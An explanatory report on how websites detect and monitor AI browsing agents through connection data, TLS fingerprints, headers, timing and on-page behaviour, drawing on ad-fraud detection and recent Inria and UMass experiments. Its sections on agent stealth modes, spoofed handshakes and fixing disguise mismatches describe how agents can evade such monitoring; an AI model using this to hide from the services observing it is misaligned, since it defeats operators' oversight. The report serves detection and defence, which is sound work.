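# Monitoring AI agents from the website's side: what logs, timing and clicks reveal

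## What a website can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Many agents work in a web browser, where they open websites, compare prices, fill in forms and pay for a person who has described the result they want. An agent connects to a website, requests pages, clicks and types, and the website can record all of this just as it can for a human visitor.

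In service-side monitoring, a website or online service observes its visitors, either itself or through a company working for it. The counterpart to service-side monitoring is agent-side controls (also called client-side controls), which are the limits, approvals and monitoring that the agent's developer or user applies. A developer can know what the user asked for and how the model reasoned, but only for its own agents. A website operator knows neither, but can watch every visitor, including agents whose developers apply no controls. What the operator can learn depends first on what information reaches the website.

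### The agent loop

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) asked seven agents and a group of students to book a flight on a honey website, a site that researchers build to record the visitors they send or attract to it. The booking form had text fields, date pickers, radio buttons and drop-down menus. All seven agents could complete it, most within about three minutes.

A user might tell an agent to find the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon on 3 March and to stop if it costs more than 200 euros. This instruction goes to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers, and the airline receives none of it. Software called the harness turns the model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes in the browser. In *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's guide for programmers connecting its model Claude to a browser, the exchange starts when the model returns a request to open a web address.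 The airline's server has nothing to record until the harness passes this request to the browser. It can then record the network address the connection came from, the time, the page requested, and the headers, which are short lines of text that name the browser, its version and its preferred language.

Next the agent has to read the page. Some agents work from screenshots. Others read the page's structure, using either the Document Object Model (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page) or the more compact accessibility tree. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, describes the accessibility tree as a view of the page's roles, names, states, values and hierarchy. Many agents combine screenshots with the page's structure. Anthropic's tool gives the model the tree as lines of text, one for each link, button or field, each with a reference number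 the model can use to specify its target.

An agent reads a copy of the page that the website has already delivered to the browser, so taking a screenshot sends nothing back to the website. The agent's behavior can still indirectly reveal how it reads the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that relies on screenshots may have to scroll before it finds a button lower down, while an agent that reads the page's structure may know about the button without scrolling.

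The harness then sends the screenshot or page text to the model, so the model's developer receives a copy of what the airline displayed, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tells programmers in its guide. The airline can't see the model's reasoning, but it can record how long the reasoning took, because nothing happens on the page in the meantime. The model's answer may contain several actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which covers agents that operate a whole desktop through screenshots, gives the example of a click, a typed phrase and a new screenshot in a single batch, which the harness runs in order. The airline sees a long pause and then a quick burst of activity.

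Carrying out the action exposes the agent more than any other step in the loop. Clicking a link produces a new request, which the server logs. Clicking a date picker may change only the page in the browser, in which case the airline can detect the click only through a page script, which is code that the website sends to the visitor's browser to record events there. Such a script can also detect how the harness carried out the action. Anthropic's tool has one command that types text and another that sets the value of a form field directly. The second command can make "Lisbon" appear in the destination field without any keystrokes.

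The loop repeats until the model produces a written answer instead of a request for another action. By then the airline has the passenger's name, the dates and the payment details from its form, as well as a record of requests and events. It does not have the price limit, and it does not know which rival airlines the agent looked at first, except that the Referer header can name the site whose link brought the visitor. An agent that misreads its instruction and books the wrong flight can therefore leave the same records as one that books the right flight.

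### Where the agent runs

An agent can use a browser in the developer's cloud, a separate browser on the user's machine, or the user's everyday browser with an extension added. OpenAI offers all three, so a website can infer little about an agent's setup from the company's name.

A cloud agent works on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome, approves access to a website if ChatGPT asks, and signs in through a secure form. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* stresses that the agent has no access to the open tabs, cookies, browsing history or passwords on the user's own computer. The connection to the website therefore comes from a data centre, through a browser that the developer has configured, often in much the same way for many customers. This arrangement is the easiest to recognise, and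 some developers make it easier still. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests so that websites can verify where they come from.

A browser on the user's machine connects from the user's home or office. Perplexity's Comet works this way, as did OpenAI's Atlas, which the UC Davis researchers tested. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August 2026 and move its functions to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and to the cloud browser. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection vendor, found that Atlas and Comet both identify themselves as ordinary Chrome, so a simple check of the browser's name misses them. According to OpenAI, the browser in the desktop app keeps its own cookies and logins and does not use the user's Chrome profile. A website might notice this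 difference from the user's usual browser.

An extension removes even that difference. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes how Claude in Chrome clicks, types and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. It can start on a page that the user already has open, so a person might choose a flight and leave the passenger details to the agent. When the agent takes over, the IP address, browser, cookies and account stay the same, and only the behaviour changes.

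When programmers build their own agents with Anthropic's browser tool, their application runs the browser, and websites see that application's network identity. An agent that runs on Claude may therefore connect from a rented server with no link to Anthropic, and blocking Anthropic's addresses will not stop it.

### Four layers of evidence

A website can collect four layers of data about an AI agent, which differ in how early they become available and what the website must do to get them.

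The first thing a website can see is the network connection, including the visitor's address and the list of encryption methods the browser supports, which it sends in order of preference as the encrypted connection opens. Kang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six agents, and two of them (Browser Use and Skyvern) listed last a method that the other four listed first. They attribute this difference to the machine rather than the agent, because Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, changes the order according to whether the processor has special hardware for one of the methods. The difference could therefore disappear if someone ran the same agent on another computer.

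Request headers and logs contain the browser's description of itself and the order and timing of its requests. The clues to an agent are often contradictions in this data. In 93% of the requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, two headers identified the browser differently. One mostly named Microsoft Edge and the other "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window.

A browser fingerprint is a set of browser and device properties, such as fonts and screen size, that helps a website recognise a visitor. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's earlier cloud agent, always reported only one font, Calibri, and 13 processor cores, whether it reported its operating system as Linux or macOS. Few household computers would report the same combination of fonts and cores.

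The remaining layer is behaviour on the page, which a website can record as requests, clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, pointer movement and the time between them. These records are usually called behavioural telemetry. In the UC Davis experiment, all seven agents' pointers jumped straight to the place of the next click, whereas the students' pointers moved across the screen in a continuous path.

A server routinely records connections and headers. To collect most of the fingerprint, as well as clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and pointer movement, it needs a page script that the visitor's browser runs. The three conventional crawlers that Kang and colleagues included for comparison ran no scripts, so they left only requests. Plain server logs still record some behaviour, since they contain the order and pace of page requests. Behaviour takes time to build up, while headers arrive with the first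 request.

Researchers disagree about what to call a page script. Wang and colleagues call theirs client-side instrumentation, "client" being the networking term for the visitor's device. Kang and colleagues write that their system needs no client-side instrumentation, although it does much the same thing, sending a script to the visitor's browser to log clicks and keystrokes. For oversight, where the code runs matters less than who controls it and who gets the data. Both scripts are service-side monitoring in this sense, because the website writes the script, delivers it with the page and receives the records, and the agent's developer need not agree or even know. However, because the script runs on the visitor's device, whoever controls that device can block it or feed it invented events.

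Controls on the agent's side can stop an action before it reaches the website. OpenAI's guide advises programmers to give the agent only the operations the task requires, limit its network access and require approval before it changes anything. If the user has set a limit of 200 euros and the fare is 260, a harness that follows this advice can hold back the click on "Pay" and show the user both figures. The airline could ask every customer to confirm, but it cannot tell that this purchase breaks the user's instruction.

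### What "detection" can mean

The word "detection" covers several questions that require different evidence. Most experiments and products address whether a visitor is an agent at all. A pointer that jumps from click to click is one example of evidence that it is.

Identifying which product or model is visiting takes more evidence than detecting that the visitor is an agent, and identifying one doesn't necessarily identify the other. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the three still left different traces. Those differences came from the harness and its surroundings. A developer could perhaps replace the model without changing the traces much.

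Identifying the person an agent acts for is harder still, even when the website is certain which product it is dealing with. OpenAI publishes network addresses for some of its services and warns that they identify its network, "not a specific user or workspace". Cloudflare's public directory entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can direct what it does. One such entry may cover millions of users. A login identifies an account but does not establish whether the account's owner sent the agent.

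Wang and colleagues built their classifier to recognise agents regardless of intent, though they list abuses that browsing agents could make worse, including scalping and credential stuffing (trying out stolen passwords in bulk). An agent that reserves four seats for a family may fill in the form exactly as an agent working for a ticket tout does. The difference shows, if at all, in the effect on the service, such as dozens of reservations that nobody pays for or hundreds of failed logins. These would be just as harmful if a human were responsible, so detecting an agent is not in itself a reason to block it.

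### Measuring accuracy

Four measures recur in the research. Suppose that 1,100 visitors come to the airline's website, 100 of them agents, and that a detector flags 120 visitors:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Total | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |

Precision is the share of flagged visitors that really are agents: 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of agents that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human visitors that it wrongly flags, 30 of 1,000, or 3%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

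F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector that does well on only one of them gets a low score. A detector that flagged every visitor would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.09. Its F1 score would be 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of about 0.55.

F1 doesn't count the 970 people whom the detector correctly ignored, so F1 alone doesn't give the false positive rate. Precision and F1 also fall when agents make up a smaller share of visitors, even if the detector works as well as before.

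Many of the published scores are for a harder task than the one in the table. Wang and colleagues sorted each visit into one of eight classes, one for each of seven agents and one for humans. Labeling a Claude session as Atlas therefore counts as a mistake, even though the label would be good enough for a website that only wanted to know whether the visitor was an agent. But the test is also easier than real use in one respect, because every visitor belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, while a real website will also receive agents that nobody has collected data on.

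## How advertising detects fraudulent traffic, and how well it works

Advertisers had to distinguish people from software long before AI agents existed, because they usually pay for each view or click, and a program can produce both. Some of the companies that now sell agent detection to websites, including HUMAN Security, started out detecting fraudulent ad traffic.

Most online ad space is sold in automated auctions. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's sales platform offers the empty space to buying platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers in the milliseconds before the page loads. The winning advertiser is charged for one impression, meaning one display of its ad. The advertiser wants a person's attention, but it receives only a record that a browser loaded the ad. A fraudster can therefore build a website, sell its ad space and use programs to load the pages. Google and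 White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) says that fraudsters forge both human audiences and the ad space of prestigious publishers. Forging ad space, called domain spoofing, makes an advertiser believe that its ad ran in a well-known newspaper when it ran on an empty page. Each view earns very little, so the fraud is profitable only with a large number of views.

### Lists first, then analysis

The Media Rating Council, a US non-profit, accredits companies that measure audiences, and accounting firms audit those companies against the council's rules. The council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) uses "invalid traffic" to mean activity that should not count in the figures on which advertisers base their payments. The term is broader than fraud, since it includes visits by search engine crawlers, which deceive nobody. It also includes clicks by people in click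 farms, who are paid to click on ads.

General invalid traffic is traffic that a company can identify through routine checks, mostly against lists. The trade body IAB Tech Lab publishes a list of known bots, which measurement companies compare with the name in each visiting browser's headers. Another list contains data-centre addresses. The Council requires companies to filter addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that consistently send invalid traffic, but exempts legitimate users whose connections pass through a data centre or who browse on a virtual machine. Routine checks also include some simple behavioural ones, such as looking for requests that come too fast, repeat too often or don't match the browser's reported details.

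Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more work to find. It includes traffic from hijacked home computers, falsified clicks and bots that pass as ordinary users. Companies look for it with statistical models, traps and device fingerprints, and often need human investigators and data from several campaigns. Every accredited company must filter general invalid traffic, but the Council only "strongly encourages" most of them to filter the sophisticated kind. The categories reflect how hard the traffic is to detect, which has little to do with how much harm it does. The Council expects some types to move from sophisticated to general as industry lists come to include them.

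Sometimes a company receives too little data to decide whether an impression is fraudulent, for instance because the visitor's browser blocked its script. In the Council's example, a company can judge 85 of 100 impressions. It must report the other 15 as unknown and give its customers a "decision rate" of 85%. Without this figure, customers could not tell that an excellent detection rate applied only to the impressions the company could judge. The company should share the rate only with customers it has vetted, because fraudsters could also use it to find where detection is weak.

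### Before or after the purchase

A buying platform can decline to bid when a visitor looks automated, which the industry calls pre-bid filtering. Or the ad can run, and a measurement company can remove the impression from the bill later.

Pre-bid filtering spares advertisers from having to reclaim money, but the Council points to two weaknesses. First, the filter has to rely on past patterns and the contents of the bid request, because the ad's script can't report anything until the ad loads. Second, refusing to bid helps fraudsters work out how they are being detected. They can send two versions of a bot, see which one still gets ads and build more like it. Discounting invalid traffic afterwards uses more evidence and reveals less to fraudsters, so the Council requires it and leaves pre-bid filtering optional. To reveal even less, companies report sophisticated invalid traffic as a total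 for the whole campaign.

The Council also gives companies 14 days after a campaign ends to make adjustments that need complex analysis. When a company discovers a new kind of invalid traffic, it has to recheck at least the previous 14 days if it still has the data. Errors generally count as material once they reach 5% of the reported activity.

### 3ve: a botnet that looked like households

In 2018 Google and White Ops (now HUMAN Security) exposed a fraud operation they had named 3ve. At its peak, 3ve sent between 3 and 12 billion bid requests a day and controlled more than a million network addresses. Those requests were a small percentage of the industry's total, and not all of them led to a sale.

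Its most elaborate part ran on home computers infected with malware called Kovter, up to 700,000 of them at a time. The malware opened a browser on a desktop hidden from the computer's owner. A control server told the browser which page to visit and which screen size, browser version and fonts to report. The browser then loaded a counterfeit of a real website, often little more than a video ad with a few links. The requests came from real household addresses, so a list of data centres could not identify them. The malware scrolled and moved the mouse in what Google and White Ops call a simplified "human" manner. It also checked every script on the page against a pattern and blocked White Ops' detection script before the browser downloaded it.

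Another part of 3ve ran its browsers in data centres and disguised them with IP addresses taken from companies. The operators used between 200,000 and 500,000 of these addresses at a time, which they hijacked by announcing false routes to the networks that direct internet traffic.

Google and White Ops could recognise 3ve's traffic and defend their own customers, but concluded that blocking its addresses would interrupt it only briefly. A third of the infected addresses changed every four weeks anyway. They obtained malware samples from other security companies to learn how the operation worked. They then assembled a group that included internet providers and antivirus firms and watched for months, taking care not to alert the operators. When the group finally disabled the infrastructure, bid requests from the infected computers fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

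Prosecutors charged eight people over two advertising-fraud rings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. Two operators of one ring, 3ve, pleaded guilty, and the department later recovered more than $15 million from Swiss bank accounts. CyberScoop put the losses at $29 million.

The 3ve takedown owed more to investigation than to detection on the page. It depended on evidence that no website could have collected from its visitors, and Google and White Ops don't say what share of 3ve's views their filters had caught beforehand. Buyers could also have rejected most of the traffic without checking whether the visitors were human. Publishers can post a public file, ads.txt, that names the companies allowed to sell their ad space, and in early 2018, 80% of 3ve's bid requests came from sellers missing from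 the relevant file.

### Adalytics: ads for bots that gave their names

3ve was hard to detect because its operators worked to hide it. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising data for brands, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study of bots whose operators mostly made no effort to hide them. The study uses records from three services that crawl the web for research, security and other benign purposes, so every visit in the data is known to have come from a bot, which is usually difficult to establish in such studies. The records span more than seven years and two million websites.

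One of the three, the HTTP Archive, should have been very easy to filter. Its crawler runs in Google's data centres, and its headers include a name that has been on the industry's bot list since 2013. The second, an anonymous company, visits about seven million websites a month, presents itself as an ordinary browser and occasionally connects through household addresses. The third, the security scanner URLScan.io, sometimes disguises itself in similar ways.

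Adalytics searched the saved pages for ads and for code showing which companies had placed or checked them. It found ads from thousands of brands. Some US Navy ads had a label referring to a charge for bot avoidance by DoubleVerify, a large verification company. On websites that used a tracking pixel from DoubleVerify's competitor Integral Ad Science (IAS), Adalytics could also see how the pixel classified each visit. It labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time and undeclared bots as human 77% of the time.

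Those figures correspond to a recall of 83% for bots that identified themselves and 23% for those that did not. They cover one product on the websites Adalytics observed, and the false positive rate cannot be calculated because the data contain no human visitors. An older test also suggested low recall. Around 2016 the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought bot traffic for a website he had set up, and by his account, which Adalytics cites, the IAS filter recognised 17% of it.

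Missing a bot that declares itself is much less understandable than missing a disguised one. PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals* quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, comparing it to mistaking a sock puppet for a person while the puppet holds up a sign saying what it is. Adalytics also identified publishers that consistently served no ads to the HTTP Archive's crawler, so filtering it was evidently possible.

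The verification companies rejected the report. DoubleVerify called it inaccurate in *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report*, and argued mainly that serving an ad is different from charging for it. DoubleVerify wrote that ads reach declared bots every day, but that it removes those impressions from its clients' billable totals before or after the bid. According to Campaign Asia, the company said it filters general invalid traffic after the bid and sophisticated invalid traffic before it. Google likewise tells advertisers that it does not bill them for clicks it has filtered as non-human.

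This is a serious objection, because a crawler's records don't show whether someone later deducted an ad. Adalytics reported that some advertisers' logs and invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. But AdExchanger's *The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* found it unclear whether the advertisers affected by the crawler impressions had been billed, so the amount of money lost is still unknown.

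The billing argument doesn't explain the IAS verdicts, though, because nobody had a reason to deduct a visit labelled human unless IAS later corrected the label. It also doesn't settle what customers thought they were buying. According to AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics*, one buyer understood from the description on The Trade Desk, a large buying platform, that DoubleVerify's tool should be able to stop declared bots in real time. Other platforms described the tools without mentioning this. In some cases, a tool correctly recognised the bot but an ad appeared anyway, so better detection would not have helped.

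### Where AI agents fit

Some verification companies have put AI agents into the existing categories of invalid traffic. According to Azad and Waters (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*, HUMAN Security counts declared automation, including "every major agentic provider", as general invalid traffic, and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. The company filters tens of millions of AI-related bid requests a week this way. Azad and Waters also say that automation is not fraud and that agents are not yet a main source of abuse. This is consistent with the classification if "invalid" means only that nobody should bill the view as human. The rule is less clear for a browser like Comet, which has a well-known maker but identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

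The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement*, published in July 2026, lists "human-involved" exposure of agents to ads among the "grey areas" of invalid traffic. The Council plans to issue new AI standards in phases until early 2027.

Suppose an airline advertises on a travel website, and an agent clicks on the ad and books a seat for someone who wanted one. The airline gained a customer, but if it was paying for people to see its name, it could fairly complain that perhaps no person saw the ad. If the click is classed as invalid traffic, the 2020 standard bars measurement companies from crediting the sale to it. The booking would then be missing from the ad's results, and the travel website might earn nothing for a click that sold a ticket. The exemption for virtual machines may not cover this case, because the Council presumably wrote it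 for people operating a remote browser themselves, and the person behind a cloud agent may not be watching.

An opinion column, AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, argues that the industry needs new language for trusted agents that act for real people. Counting agent traffic separately would probably serve advertisers better than labeling it valid or invalid, since those who want human attention could exclude agents and those who want sales could include them. The Media Rating Council already encourages companies to separate declared crawlers that have the publisher's permission from other invalid traffic in their reports.

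### From ad fraud to agents

An advertising measurement company that misjudges a visitor can correct the bill the following week, but an airline's website has to decide during the visit whether to let an agent reserve the last four seats. The nearest equivalent in advertising is pre-bid filtering, which uses less evidence than analysis after the fact and reveals more to fraudsters about how they are detected. A website is somewhat better off than a bidder because it can gather evidence as the visitor moves through the booking form and can delay some decisions. For example, the airline can release unpaid seats after an hour or review a suspicious order before issuing the ticket. Such delays also make it harder for an abusive operator to work out what exposed the agent.

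Wrongly blocking a visitor can also do more harm than wrongly discounting an ad view. If a company discounts a human view, the publisher loses the price of one impression and can dispute the decision, but a passenger whom the airline wrongly blocks may miss a flight. Agents are still a small share of visitors, about 2% of online traffic according to a vendor's figure in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, so even a low error rate could block more people than agents.

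Ad fraud also leaves much more data to analyse than agent visits do. A fraudster who earns a fraction of a cent per view has to fake millions of views, and the repetition produces patterns even when each visit looks human. An agent may visit an airline's website once, book a flight and never return. The difference shrinks if a company monitors many websites, because thousands of users may send the same agent product, with the same fingerprint, to those sites. It shrinks further when ticket touts use agents, because they also need volume.

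Detecting ad fraud differs from monitoring agents mainly in what a correct detection proves. A fraudster sells the advertiser views that are supposed to come from humans, so evidence that a program loaded the page is enough to void the sale. With the same evidence about an agent, the airline learns only that a customer may have delegated a chore. Unless the airline excludes all agents, it still has to find out whether this one is doing harm, and ad-fraud detection methods were not designed to determine that.

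A website monitoring agents can still use several of these practices. It can check declared names and addresses first, as the advertising industry does, provided it acts on the result. It can treat visitors who block its script as unknown instead of assuming they are bots. It can also copy Adalytics' design on a small scale by sending its own agents through the booking form and counting how many its detector labels as human. To learn how many customers the same detector would turn away, it would need a second test with real people.

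## Server logs and connection data: the Inria and UMass experiments

An airline that must decide during a visit whether to let an AI agent reserve seats would ideally know what kind of visitor it has before the first click. By then, its server has already received the visitor's network address, the message that opened the encrypted connection and the headers of several requests. In 2026, researchers at the French institute Inria and at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) measured how much this data reveals about AI agents.

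### Reading the handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic. The browser and server must agree on an encryption method first, so the browser starts by sending a readable message called the ClientHello. This message lists the TLS versions the browser supports, its cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), its extensions (optional features, such as resuming an earlier connection) and the version of HTTP it wants to use. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) explains that the lists depend on the program or the TLS library it uses. Programs written in Go therefore tend to send the same lists as each other, and different ones from Chrome.

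A TLS fingerprint condenses the message into a short code that a server can log and compare. One widely used method is JA4. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a 2024 article for Cloudflare, take apart the JA4 code that Chrome then produced on Linux:

`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`

The `t` means that the connection uses TCP, the older of the web's two transport protocols, and `13` means that the browser supports TLS 1.3. The `d` means that the browser named the domain it wanted to reach. The browser offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions, and asked for HTTP/2 (`h2`). The last two parts are hashes, which are short strings computed from a longer text. The first is computed from the sorted list of cipher suites, and the second from the sorted list of extensions together with the signature methods. Swapping one extension for another completely changes the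 second hash but leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

Sorting the lists solved a problem with an older method, JA3, which Salesforce's *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S* dates to 2017. JA3 kept the extensions in the order they arrived. In early 2023 Google made Chrome shuffle that order, so the same browser produced a new JA3 code with each connection. JA4 avoids this but loses some information. For example, JA4 codes don't show the difference in encryption order that Kang and colleagues traced to the processor. The researchers found it because they also logged the unsorted lists.

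The codes change as browsers do. For the Inria study, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded visits from Chrome 144 on Linux. Over TCP, its code matched the one above except for the last hash, because one extension had changed. The only tool that still produced the old code was the cloud version of the agent Browser Use, although its browsers also reported their version as Chrome 144. In this experiment, then, a code that ordinary Chrome users had in 2024 came only from an agent. According to Bocharov and Martinetti, some Cloudflare customers have also blocked an unfamiliar fingerprint and then found that it belonged to a new browser release.

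The handshake alone can be almost enough to identify older bots. In *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026) trained a classifier on a public database of JA4 codes. On 39,080 test records it reached an F1 score of 0.973, and it wrongly flagged 336 of the 29,037 records labelled benign, or 1.2%. The score may be too high, because they labelled a record as a bad bot if its application field contained the word "bot", and they list the same field among the classifier's inputs. Most web agents control a real browser, and Jarad and Bıçakcı warn that the method cannot distinguish a bot that does this from a person, because the browser sends the same ClientHello for both.

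### Headers and timing

The Accept-Language header gives a visitor's preferred language, and its absence is a clear sign of a bot, according to APNIC. Four of the six agents in the UMass study (AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) left the header out of nearly every request, while Browser Use and Skyvern always included it.

Browser Use's requests had a different flaw, in the Sec-Fetch headers, which browsers add to describe what a request is for and whether it came from another page. In 89% of its requests, these headers had combinations of values that Kang and colleagues consider impossible in a real browser. An image request marked as coming from no page would be one example, since images load as part of a page. Skyvern's headers looked the most human, but 13% of its connections had an arrangement of HTTP/2 fields that no other agent used, which suggests that a program other than Chrome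 sent some of the requests.

A real browser also sends its headers in a fixed order. Kang and colleagues found a different order in almost every page request from every agent (209 of 210 for ChatGPT), and suggest that the agents rearrange headers as part of their reasoning. That is hard to believe, because the browser writes the headers and they normally never reach the model. A recording fault seems at least as likely, and the study gives no equivalent count for people. But when the researchers removed header order and other features that could identify the machine, the F1 score from headers fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

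Some agents leave almost nothing in a website's records except headers. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) asked nine coding agents and six AI assistants to fetch programming documentation from a test website, three times each. They made between one and four requests per task, and the server recorded no clicks or scrolling. Each tool's headers stayed the same in all three trials, but many named only a general-purpose program. Claude Code appeared as `axios/1.8.4`, and Cline and Junie, two other agents, both appeared as `curl/8.4.0`, as would any script using those programs. A website's operator can therefore easily tell that software is reading the documentation, but often can't tell that a language model chose the page.

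The log also contains the time of each request. In the UMass study, ChatGPT sent requests in bursts separated by long pauses, and 7 of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds. Claude and Gemini both worked at a steady pace, Claude quickly and Gemini slowly. Over full sessions, timing alone gave an overall F1 score of 0.85, but the score for recognising people was the lowest, at 0.54. After the first few requests, the overall score was only about 0.3. Pace also depends on the task and the network, and a customer who stops to find a passport may leave the same gap in the log as an agent waiting for its model.

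### Telling agents, bots and people apart

The Inria researchers built ten honey websites, one without protection and nine with different defences. The defences included robots.txt (a file that asks bots to stay away), CAPTCHAs, a calculation that the visitor's browser had to perform, and Cloudflare's free protection. The researchers sent twelve tools to these sites: three simple downloaders, three programs that control a browser by script, and six web agents. The agents had to fill in a short form and publish a post. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits. They made 40 of these visits themselves, on two laptops, and the tools made the rest. They also recorded uninvited traffic until May and found no clear match with any of the six agents.

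Some agents passed every defence tested, and when an agent failed, the defence was not always the reason. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to solve one of the CAPTCHAs, and the researchers counted these visits as blocked. They report that agents running on Claude models may cite safety guidelines when they refuse. An agent-side control had stopped these visits, but the website's log would show only a visitor who gave up.

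Even when an agent got past a defence, the researchers could still identify it afterwards from the data they had recorded. Kang and colleagues tested the same thing with 300 sessions: 30 people completed one each, and six agents and three traditional crawlers completed 30 each. The people and agents visited seven pages with small tasks, such as entering an email address or answering a quiz question.

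Both teams trained classifiers to name the tool behind each visit, with people as one of the possible answers. They reached these F1 scores:

| Evidence | Inria | UMass |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | – |
| TLS | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Address and TLS | 0.79 | – |
| Headers | – | 0.79 |
| Request timing | – | 0.85 |
| Browser fingerprint, including headers | 0.93 | – |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 1.00 |
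| Everything the study recorded | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Neither study gives a combined score for everything a plain server log can contain. The Inria team counted headers as part of the browser fingerprint, most of which requires a page script, and the UMass team scored TLS, headers and timing separately. The TLS scores differ partly because the Inria classifier had only the JA4 code, while the UMass classifier had 36 details of the TLS and HTTP/2 connection. Another reason is that several of the tools in the Inria study shared the same laptops.

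Traditional crawlers were the easiest to recognise. In the UMass study, the classifier identified all three without error from TLS or headers alone. With the same data, it could not distinguish Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections were almost identical, and its F1 score for Gemini was zero. This matters little for detecting agents in general, as long as the classifier mistakes Gemini for Claude and not for a person. Its score for people was 0.97 on TLS and 0.95 on headers, but all 30 people used the same laptop, so it may have partly learned to recognise the laptop. When the researchers removed the features that could reveal the machine, the TLS score for people fell to 0.84.

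Behaviour on the page separated the agents that looked identical in the logs. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed text one character at a time, with about 40 to 70 key presses per session, but differed slightly in their typing and pointer movements. Skyvern filled in fields without pressing any keys. One button appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. The classifier's 100% accuracy is therefore partly a result of how the test was designed. Four agents skipped the last task in all 30 runs, for instance, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had reached. An airline's booking form would not provide the same clues. The 100% figure also excludes the crawlers, which ran no page script.

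It also requires a complete session. After three requests, the combined F1 score was only a little above 0.6. A single page with a few images can produce that many requests, so a website could do roughly this well by the time its first page loads. By the time behaviour helps much, an agent may already have copied the prices it was sent to collect.

### When concealment backfires

Two of the agents in the Inria study, Crawl4AI and Browser Use, advertise stealth modes. One CAPTCHA service accepted both agents in their ordinary modes but rejected them in stealth mode. In some visits, Crawl4AI's stealth mode identified its browser as Chrome 95, when the researchers' own Chrome was version 144. It also reported a non-standard permission setting. Browser Use's ordinary cloud service connected mostly through household addresses, with only 2% of its addresses in data centres. In stealth mode, 98%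 of its addresses were in data centres, which Fayolle and colleagues think may be a configuration error.

A disguise usually changes some properties of the browser while others still match the real machine, and the mismatch is a clue. But stealth made the agents fare worse against only some defences, not all, and it left their TLS codes largely unchanged. The study covers only features that ordinary customers can switch on. An operator who tests a disguise against detectors, as ad fraudsters do, could fix such mismatches before anyone else noticed them.

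Researchers disagree about how hard it is to fake the handshake. Kang and colleagues rank it as the hardest layer to imitate, because the operator has to modify the browser's TLS software, but they did not test any deliberately disguised agents. Bocharov and Martinetti write that fingerprints are easy to spoof, and Jarad and Bıçakcı mention specialised software that copies a browser's ClientHello exactly. An agent that runs in an ordinary copy of Chrome has little need to fake a handshake, since it sends a genuine one.

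### Cloud browsers and the user's own browser

Cloud agents were the easiest to identify from connection data. In its TLS handshake, ChatGPT Agent offered 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, a combination no other tool in the Inria study shared, and TLS alone identified it every time. Browser Use and Skyvern were harder to recognise by IP address because their visits each came through about 35 different network operators. Address and TLS data together still classified all the cloud agents correctly.

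The same evidence could not distinguish agents on the researchers' own laptops from human visitors. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw worked through the installed copy of Chrome, so they had the same IP address and TLS codes as the human visitors. Claude for Chrome also returned a cookie that the website had set during a human visit.

The browser fingerprint separated these agents from people, but some of the differences may be accidental. The human visits most often reported a screen of 2560 by 1440 pixels, while Claude's most often reported 1920 by 1080, probably because of the monitors on the researchers' desks. Some of the human visits also came from Firefox, which Claude for Chrome never used. A customer at home would have the same screen and browser with or without the agent. With only 40 human visits, about eight in each test, the study is also too small to show how often a website would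 mistake a customer for an agent.

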